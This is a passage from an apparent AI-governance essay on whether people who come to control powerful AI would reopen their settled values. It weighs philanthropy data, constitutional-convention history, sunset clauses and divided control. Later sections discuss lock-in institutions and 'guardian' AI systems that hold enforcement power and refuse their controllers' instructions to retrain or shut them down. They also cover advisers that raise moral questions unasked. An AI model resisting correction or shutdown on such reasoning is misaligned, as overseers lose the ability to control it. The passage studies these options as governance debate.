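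Davidson also gives a counterargument very similar to Herd's. People with these traits often mistreat others to get something, and someone who already rules a world of abundance has less to gain, so they might behave better once their power was secure.

Herd guesses that truly malevolent people make up less than 1% of humanity but accepts that they are overrepresented in positions of power. Suppose the share is 1% and such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to gain control. The chance that a controller is malevolent is then

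(0.01 × 10) ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.99),

or about 9%, which is near the top of Herd's range. If they are 30 times as likely, it is 23%. The multiplier would probably be higher for a coup than for an election or for a company that simply built the best product.

A contest for control of AI could also favor people who are less likely to reopen settled values, even if the winners aren't monsters. They are likely to be unusually sure of themselves. If they broke laws or promises to win, participants in an open debate about values might condemn what they did. Past rulers who convened debates tended to keep their own misdeeds off the agenda.

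### Wanting the good, or wanting particular things

Two controllers might both tell their AI systems to protect rainforests, one because they love rainforests and the other because they want to do whatever is best and believe that protecting rainforests is best. If they learned that the same resources would do more good elsewhere, only the second would change course. Philosophers say that the first wants the good *de re* (the particular thing, in this case rainforests) and the second wants it *de dicto* (whatever turns out to be good). The second controller has a much stronger reason to ask whether their values are mistaken.

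In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that superintelligent advice would make many people like the second controller. They think people today mostly want more of the things they like, including their own power. Politicians pick advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Controllers could use AI the same way. They could also permit reflection only if it never contradicted, for example, their religion or the priority of human interests.

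A sound argument might not persuade them either. Suppose you suspect that after ages of careful thought you would no longer see why your partner's interests deserve special weight, and would spend the money for their birthday present on somebody else. Most people would buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would see a far more reflective version of themselves as an alien whose advice they needn't take. And an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thinking may not persuade them today, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

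Even if there are moral facts for an AI to discover, that doesn't make controllers much more likely to reopen settled values. If believing a moral fact automatically makes people want to act on it, controllers with something to lose may prefer not to find out, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If belief doesn't have that effect, they could learn the truth and carry on as before.

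If there are no such facts, honest reflection could lead different people to very different conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after each walks 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People's values may look similar now partly because so few people have reflected at length. Outside pressure also keeps values similar. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the American government. Controllers wouldn't face that sort of pressure, so they could think more independently but could also become much stranger.

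Herd is more hopeful and expects most people's reflection to end in something like concern for everyone's welfare and freedom, with plenty of room for their own projects. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply to this kind of view that two people who came to care only about happiness might still disagree about which experiences are happiest, and so about what to fill the galaxies with.

They are more hopeful about bargaining. A minority who wanted whatever is best could trade with people who wanted other things, and both might get most of what they cared about. This is less likely when only a few people hold power, because the minority may not be among them. Suppose one person in 100 wants whatever is best and controllers resemble the general population. The chance that at least one controller has this motive is then 1% with a single controller, about 5% with five, and 63% with 100. This is a reason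 to want many controllers, whereas Herd wants few because rivals might fight.

### What very rich people do with their money

Herd's claim that generosity would cost controllers almost nothing has an economic version. People soon run out of worthwhile things to buy for themselves, but there are always more people to help. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

√(dollars spent on themselves) + 0.001 × (dollars spent on others).

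The first few dollars they spend on themselves add a lot to their satisfaction, but after $250,000, they get more satisfaction from giving another dollar away. So with the same level of kindness, they would give away nothing if they had $200,000, three-quarters of their money if they had $1 million, and nearly all of it if they had $1 billion.

The argument fails if the controllers also have a selfish desire that never wears off. Forethought gives the example of a controller who spends almost everything on simulations of themselves.

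Billionaires offer a rough test. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The giving figure is indirect. According to the paper's footnotes, people worth more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so the calculation assumes that they did about a quarter of the giving. Elliott (2024), in *Super-rich are giving away more of their money than ever before*, reports that billionaires accounted for 8% of all giving by individuals in 2022. Since worldwide giving from every source was about $810 billion, billionaires can't have given much more than $65 billion.

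The answer is similar with more recent data. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) estimates billionaires' total wealth at $15.1 trillion in 2025, while Forbes reported $20.1 trillion in its 2026 list. Giving has probably grown too. The 50 biggest American donors gave or pledged 35% more in 2025 than in 2024, after inflation (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026), and that total excludes MacKenzie Scott, who gave more than $7 billion (Lake, 2026). If all billionaires together now give between $50 billion and $67.5 billion (35% more), they give away between 5% and 9% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

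A different measure gives a much higher figure. Bradach (2026), in *Slow Philanthropy*, reports that American households with at least $500 million give away 1.2% of their assets each year, which is 24% of a 5% return. Rich Americans may give more than rich people elsewhere, and many of these households have less than $1 billion, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 6% figure. Bradach also finds that the rate has held steady while these households grew much richer. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says giving also stayed at about 1% to 1.5% a year through two earlier waves of wealth. If the simple version of the diminishing-returns argument were right, the rate should have risen.

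However, income may be the wrong comparison, because billionaires reinvest most of what they earn. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that giving might be 20–50% of what they spend, and some of what they reinvest may go to charity when they die. Herd could add that billionaires still compete with one another and that a founder who gives away shares may lose control of the company, while satisfied controllers would have neither problem.

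Individuals also differ enormously in how much they give. Scott has given away 46% of her fortune, according to a Forbes estimate cited by Fortune (2026), whereas the lifetime giving of America's 25 leading philanthropists equals 14% of their combined wealth, according to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*. Some of the people who may end up controlling AI say they will be unusually generous. Anthropic's founders, for example, have pledged to increase their giving, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving as Anthropic funnels AI fortunes*. But Bradach's main finding is that very rich people give much more slowly than they say they want to.

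A field experiment suggests that wealth changes what people can afford more than it changes their character. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop had envelopes of money misdelivered to homes in a Dutch city. Rich households passed them on to the intended recipients more often than poor ones. After accounting for the financial strain of being poor, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others. This supports Herd's view that generosity becomes easier with abundance, but not the further claim that people become better.

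Generosity also doesn't imply a willingness to reconsider one's values. Elliott notes that education is the most popular cause among the very rich, and leading American universities benefit from a tradition of alumni giving. Most of these donors presumably give to something they already love. A controller could likewise give half the galaxies to humanity because they already love it, without ever asking whether anyone had been left out.

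### What a doubt is worth

Some controllers might sincerely think their values could be wrong, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. A controller who knew everything about how digital minds work might still not know whether it was wrong to switch them off. If they were 80% sure it wasn't, they could act on that best guess and ignore the 20% chance that it was, or they could take that chance seriously because the wrong would be so great.

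Decision theorists measure the worth of such a doubt by the value of information, the expected gain from being able to choose again after learning more. Suppose a controller thinks there is a 20% chance that their settled values are badly wrong, and that correcting them would regain 50 units of whatever they care about. A deliberation that was sure to find the mistake would be worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 units. It would also use up time and effort that the controller values at 2 units, and carry a 15% chance that they would lose a position they value at 100.

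| What the controller does | Expected gain from correcting mistakes | Time and trouble | Expected loss of position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binding deliberation, position at risk | 10 | 2 | 15 | −7 |
| Binding deliberation, position guaranteed | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Private study that finds half the mistakes | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The controller declines the risky deliberation despite honest doubt, and loss aversion would make them decline more firmly. They would accept it only if they thought the chance of being wrong was at least 34%, since 0.34 × 50 = 17. Few people think there is a one-in-three chance that their deepest values are badly mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that people generally don't act as though they were profoundly ignorant about morality, so even 20% may be too high.

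A guarantee that the controller will stay in power changes the answer, but it also removes from the debate the option of letting somebody else hold power. If 20 of the 50 units could be regained only through that option, a deliberation that left the controller in place would be worth 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 4. The controller would still accept it and prefer it to private study.

All of this assumes that the controller counts the 50 as a gain. The controller who loves rainforests might not, because a process that could stop them caring about rainforests would look like a threat to the forests. The better the arguments were, the more dangerous the process would seem. That controller would then place a high value on information only for questions about how to protect trees.

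Ordinary curiosity would most likely lead a controller to study settled values privately. A controller could have AI systems do the equivalent of a thousand years of research on the treatment of digital minds, read the conclusions and decide what to do about them. This would reveal some moral mistakes. But it wouldn't count as reopening those values, because only the controller could act on the findings, and the mistakes that benefited the controller most would be the easiest to leave uncorrected.

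## Can reopening be arranged before anyone is secure?

Private study would leave the controllers free to ignore whatever they learned, so people who want settled values reopened might try to get a binding promise early. As of late 2026, nobody knows which company or government, if any, will control the most powerful AI systems. Any contender could lose, so each has a selfish reason to want the winner bound by such a promise.

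### Agreeing before anyone has won

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the reasoning in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People voting on a single tax usually know whether they will pay it. But when they choose the rules for making all later decisions, they can't tell how often they will lose, so even selfish people have reason to choose rules that protect losers. The philosopher John Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asking what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing nothing of their own wealth, talents or beliefs about how to live. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment about fairness, but real negotiators can be in the position Buchanan and Tullock describe.

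Suppose three equally matched developers are racing to control AI. A duty to reopen settled values would lower the winner's payoff by 30 and raise each loser's by 20.

| | Winner gets | Each loser gets | Expected value with a one-in-three chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to reopen | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Duty to reopen | 70 | 20 | 37 |

All three should accept the duty. But a developer that puts its chance of winning at p will accept only if 70p + 20(1 − p) > 100p, which means p must be below 40%. If each thinks it has a 50% chance, all three will refuse, although they can't all be right. The people who lead such companies are probably more confident than most.

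Diminishing returns make agreement easier. If each developer values its share at the square root of its size, it should accept the duty whenever it thinks its chance of winning is below about 73%, because getting 20 instead of 0 if it loses matters much more to it than getting 100 instead of 70 if it wins.

However, the contenders know that none of them will turn out to be a farm animal or a digital mind, so uncertainty about who will win the race gives them no selfish reason to protect either. They might readily agree to reopen the division of the galaxies but leave out the treatment of animals.

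The harder problem comes after the race, when the winner can keep its promise and get 70 or break it and try to get 100. Suppose a winner that breaks its promise gets nothing if the losers manage to punish it. It will then keep the promise only if their chance of success is at least 30%. Elites who offered money to the poor also had trouble making their promises credible, but the poor could at least threaten them again. A winner that needs nobody faces almost no chance of punishment, so the agreement has to include something that still works when the losers have no power left.

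### A question that comes round by itself

Fourteen American states have tried to bind incumbents in advance. Their constitutions require officials to ask voters, at fixed intervals, whether to hold a convention that could rewrite the constitution. Five states ask every 10 years, Michigan every 16, and eight, including New York, every 20.

The device exists because legislators seldom want a convention. Delegates might weaken the legislature, raise subjects that legislators would rather avoid, or become well known and run against them, as the political scientist John Dinan explains in *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions* (2022). Of the 250 state conventions he counts since the 1770s, legislators chose to call only 82 for reasons unconnected with joining, leaving or rejoining the Union. They often did so because they could control the agenda or the membership, or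 because a governor had won over the public. Some gave in after campaigners for fairer electoral districts turned to mob violence and threats of revolution.

An automatic ballot question on whether to call a constitutional convention bypasses the legislators. Where one exists, the premise that nobody can compel the people in power to hold a deliberation no longer holds. It also guards against neglect, because voters get the question on a set date whether or not anyone has thought about it. Such questions have led to 25 conventions, most of them in New Hampshire.

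Some early constitutions were stricter. New Hampshire's of 1784 required a convention after seven years, and Georgia's of 1789 required one in 1795. Both conventions met. In 1792 New Hampshire changed its rule to let voters decide every seven years whether to hold one.

### Thirty-eight votes and no convention

Voters now reject almost every call for a constitutional convention. The State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 19 votes between 1965 and 1984. Seven led to a convention, the last of them in Rhode Island. States have held 38 more votes since, counting those in Rhode Island in 2024 and Michigan in 2026, and none has led to a convention.

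| Vote | Share in favour | Convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island, 1984 | 53.8% | Yes |
| Hawaii, 1996 | 50.6% | No |
| New Hampshire, 2002 | 49.1% | No |
| Maryland, 2010 | 54.4% | No |
| New York, 2017 | 17.0% | No |
| Alaska, 2022 | 29.6% | No |
| Rhode Island, 2024 | 37.6% | No |
| Michigan, 2026 | About 24.5% (early count) | No |

Michigan voted against holding a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. Dailey (2026), in *'Money Out of Politics' ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*, reports that 75.5% of voters were against it when the Associated Press called the result, with 15% of the votes counted. Michigan voters had also rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010.

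Organised opposition is part of the explanation. Iron Mountain Daily News (2025) reported that opponents in Michigan formed a campaign committee more than a year before the vote. *Michigan elections* (House, 2026) reports that business groups, labour unions and other campaigners later spent nearly $3 million. Planned Parenthood and Right to Life, which oppose each other on abortion, both joined the opposition. Hardly anyone campaigned in favour. In August a journalist for Michigan Public's *The Mids* (2026) found the subject hard to research because there was "no real movement behind it".

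Many of these groups feared losing something they already had. In Michigan, opponents warned that a convention might overturn the right to abortion that voters had added to the constitution in 2022. The political scientist Gerald Benjamin told Governing (2017) that people in New York worried about pensions, environmental protections and the rights of the poor, though he thought the fears overblown. Lewis, Collens and Cutler (2019), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, analysed two surveys of New York's registered voters during that campaign and concluded that voters had taken cautious positions to minimise what they might lose. Campaign messages and the views of political leaders reinforced this caution.

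Dinan discusses the same fears in *Explaining and Assessing the Decline of State Constitutional Conventions* (2022). Polls often show a majority for a convention until the last weeks of the campaign, when opponents persuade voters that the delegates could do anything. Dinan thinks this danger is small, because every convention in the past century has submitted its proposals to the voters, who have rejected several of them. A second fear, which is harder to answer, is that delegates might faithfully carry out the wishes of living voters and so remove protections that an earlier generation won. Thomas Jefferson thought each generation should be free to do this, while James Madison thought people should revere their constitution.

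Voters who reject a convention may still want change, because states now have other ways to amend their constitutions that let people change one provision without exposing the rest. On the day they rejected a convention, Michigan's voters passed a citizens' initiative to ban campaign spending by some utilities and government contractors. Secure controllers might offer no such alternative. Still, the record suggests that a duty to ask whether to reopen settled values would seldom lead to reopening them, particularly if the people who answered were comfortable and had something to protect.

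It would be safer to make the meeting itself automatic, as New Hampshire and Georgia did. Florida has a modern version with two commissions, one or the other of which meets every ten years, that can put constitutional changes directly to the voters. Voters have the final say on the proposals, but the commissions don't need their approval to meet. Even this arrangement could end if the public tired of it. In 2022 about 54% of Florida's voters supported abolishing the more powerful commission, which survived only because abolition needed 60%.

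### When officials don't ask

Oklahoma's constitution requires the question at least once every 20 years, but officials last asked it in 1970. According to the Clearinghouse, the legislature refused to ask it when a vote was due in 1990, and in 1994 asked voters to repeal the requirement instead. Voters kept the requirement, but the legislature continued to ignore it.

In August 2026 Governor Kevin Stitt ordered a vote for 6 April 2027. The current attorney general and a former one said he had no authority to do so, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Stitt move creating Oklahoma ballot measure is illegal, critics say* (2026). In September a former legislator asked the state's Supreme Court to rule that only the legislature can submit the question, as Hoberock (2026) reports in *Lawsuit filed to stop Oklahoma Constitutional Convention vote*. If the court agrees, fulfilling the duty will again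 depend on the legislators it was meant to bypass.

Officials can also argue about what counts as approval. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted for a convention than against it, but neither state held one. The legislatures used vague wording to argue that the measure needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including people who left that question blank.

These legislators faced elections, courts and newspapers, and they still avoided a written duty for decades. Controllers who faced none of these could presumably avoid one more easily, so rules made in advance would need an enforcer that the controllers couldn't ignore.

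### Institutions that don't forget

AI systems might be that enforcer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The first is about preserving the goal. People can't ask the writers of an old constitution about a new problem, but an institution could store whole AI minds that understood its founders' purposes and could judge new cases. Spare copies would protect these minds from damage. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of containing an error at a given point, the majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

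The second part is about loyalty. AI systems have to keep learning about the world, and what they learn might change their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to versions it had already tested, and use less experienced versions to supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers.

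Finally, the institution has to survive. If it had overwhelming economic and military power, it could keep copies of everything it needed in many places and watch for anyone building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues think that only something like an alien civilisation or running out of usable resources would then be likely to stop it.

They argue that such institutions are feasible, not that people will build them. They also assume that researchers can align AI well enough, though an institution with no rivals could use slow and expensive methods.

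The lock-in methods described in this work could also protect a duty to reopen settled values, though the work is usually read as a warning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They also point out that rivals who distrust one another could jointly design an AI system around a compromise and give it enough military power to enforce that compromise. The three developers in the earlier example could build such a system before the race ended. Every 50 years, the system would convene an assembly, provide the computing power the assembly needed and carry out its decisions, whatever the winner of the race wanted.

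In principle, this solves the problem of the broken promise. The guardian would be stronger than the controllers, so it could compel them, and they would not be completely secure. But the rivals would have to hand over real power while they were still competing, and whoever was ahead would have the least reason to agree. Each would also need to check that the others had not trained the guardian to obey a secret instruction.

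### Who could cancel the duty?

Anyone who could retrain the guardian, shut it down, or redefine what counted as an assembly could cancel the duty. If the winner could do any of these things, the duty would last only as long as the winner chose to keep it.

A minimal alignment target makes this more likely. An AI system that simply follows its controller's instructions will follow an instruction to forget the meeting. A useful guardian would have to refuse that instruction, which is the danger Max Harms wants to avoid. Developers could limit the risk by giving the guardian a single narrow ground for refusal, but it would still need enough power to enforce that refusal.

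If nobody could cancel the duty, the guardian would in effect become a controller, and any mistake in its design could last as long as the guardian did. If its founders gave seats in the assembly only to humans, and digital minds turned out to matter, their exclusion would be as hard to undo as the duty. The founders could let the assembly amend the rules, perhaps requiring two assemblies 50 years apart to agree before anyone could abolish the duty. That would protect against one bad or manipulated assembly, but not against a public that stayed comfortable for a century.

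The methods that prevent drift could also prevent moral progress. Finnveden and colleagues describe one sign of drift, which is that an earlier version of an AI system hears a fair summary of a later version's views and is confident that the later version has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. Many people in 1700 would have reacted that way to votes for women. An institution afraid enough of drift might stop investigating philosophical ideas altogether. The guardian would therefore have to protect the procedure for reaching answers without favoring any answer. That may be hard to specify, because whether people judge a debate fair often depends on what they think of the result.

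### Powers that run out

Death has been the closest thing to a time limit on a ruler's values. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators evidently fall to other dangers before aging would remove them. Secure controllers with very good medicine would face neither those dangers nor death from aging.

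A sunset clause could supply the missing date. It ends a law or a power at a fixed time unless somebody renews it. After 1689, English monarchs could not keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament usually authorized military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a monarch who wanted an army had to keep calling Parliament.

Such a clause might stop AI systems from accepting new orders from the controllers after 30 years unless an assembly renewed the controllers' authority. This challenges the premise that present arrangements favour the controllers, because they could no longer keep their position by doing nothing. Status quo bias might also come to favour the assembly, although people might still see the familiar arrangement as the status quo after its legal authority had ended.

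Sunset clauses usually fail through routine renewal. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An assembly would find it even harder to refuse renewal if it feared that defence or food production might stop. To avoid this, the AI systems would have to keep essential services running after the deadline and refuse only new orders. The controllers could also retrain the systems before the deadline, which English monarchs could not do to their soldiers.

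### Several people who can call the meeting

Another approach is to divide control. Different companies, governments or courts could each hold part of what is needed to retrain the most powerful AI systems, such as the computers, the access codes or a legal veto. No single holder could then cancel a duty to reopen settled values, and each might be able to make the others honour it. If this worked, the premise that nobody else can compel the controllers would be false.

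How well it worked would depend on how many holders had to agree to the meeting. Suppose there are five holders, and each has an independent 2% chance of wanting a deliberation in any year.

| Who must agree to call it | Chance of a meeting in a year |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 9.6% |
| Any three of the five | 0.008%, or about once in 13,000 years |

A rule that let any one holder convene the deliberation would therefore make it far more likely to happen than a rule that required a majority. The others could still demand broad agreement before its conclusions took effect. To stop one holder from calling meetings constantly, the rules could let each holder call one per decade.

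The calculation assumes that the holders think independently, which may not last. Five holders satisfied with the same arrangements might all lose interest, or they might agree not to raise the subject, as Palmerston and Derby did with electoral reform. One might gradually gain control of the others. If they didn't get along, they might go to war, as Seth Herd fears. The arrangement therefore requires holders who are independent enough not to collude, but not so hostile that they fight.

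### Advisers that raise the subject themselves

The devices described so far are meant to override the controllers' wishes. Developers could also try to influence those wishes through AI character, the dispositions that training gives an AI system. In March 2026 Forethought published two essays by William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, *The importance of AI character* and *AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial*. A proactively prosocial AI system could, for example, raise moral questions that its users hadn't asked about. If a controller asked for a plan to run farms, the system might add a short account of how the plan would affect the animals and why some people would object.

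This addresses the assumption that secure people, left to themselves, won't start a process they might lose from, because the controllers would no longer be left entirely to themselves. It would be most useful against neglect. A regular prompt would raise the chance that a controller begins to reflect. In the earlier comparison, if that chance rose from 0.1% to 1% a year while the chance that they close reflection off stayed at 0.1%, the probability that reflection came first would rise from 50% to 91%.

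AI advisers that question their controllers are also the easiest device to introduce, since companies already choose how their models behave and no rival has to give up any power. By the time one company or person was secure, the controllers might have spent years with such advisers and come to see being questioned as normal.

The plan would fail most simply if the controller told the AI system to stop prompting them to reconsider settled values. One irritated remark would silence a system that obeyed, but a system that refused would be harder to correct. Developers could choose something in between, such as a yearly reminder that the controller could postpone but not delete. However, people soon learn to ignore reminders, and a controller with full access could still remove it.

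The same disposition might have more effect on ordinary users. If AI systems regularly asked billions of people what they thought about digital minds or the settlement of space, more people might come to want a deliberation. But whoever trained the systems would decide which questions they asked and how they framed them, which is very close to the cheap persuasion Kunievsky describes. An AI adviser that asked whether digital minds deserved rights might also have a personal interest in the answer, and a controller who didn't want to hear the question could dismiss it for that reason.
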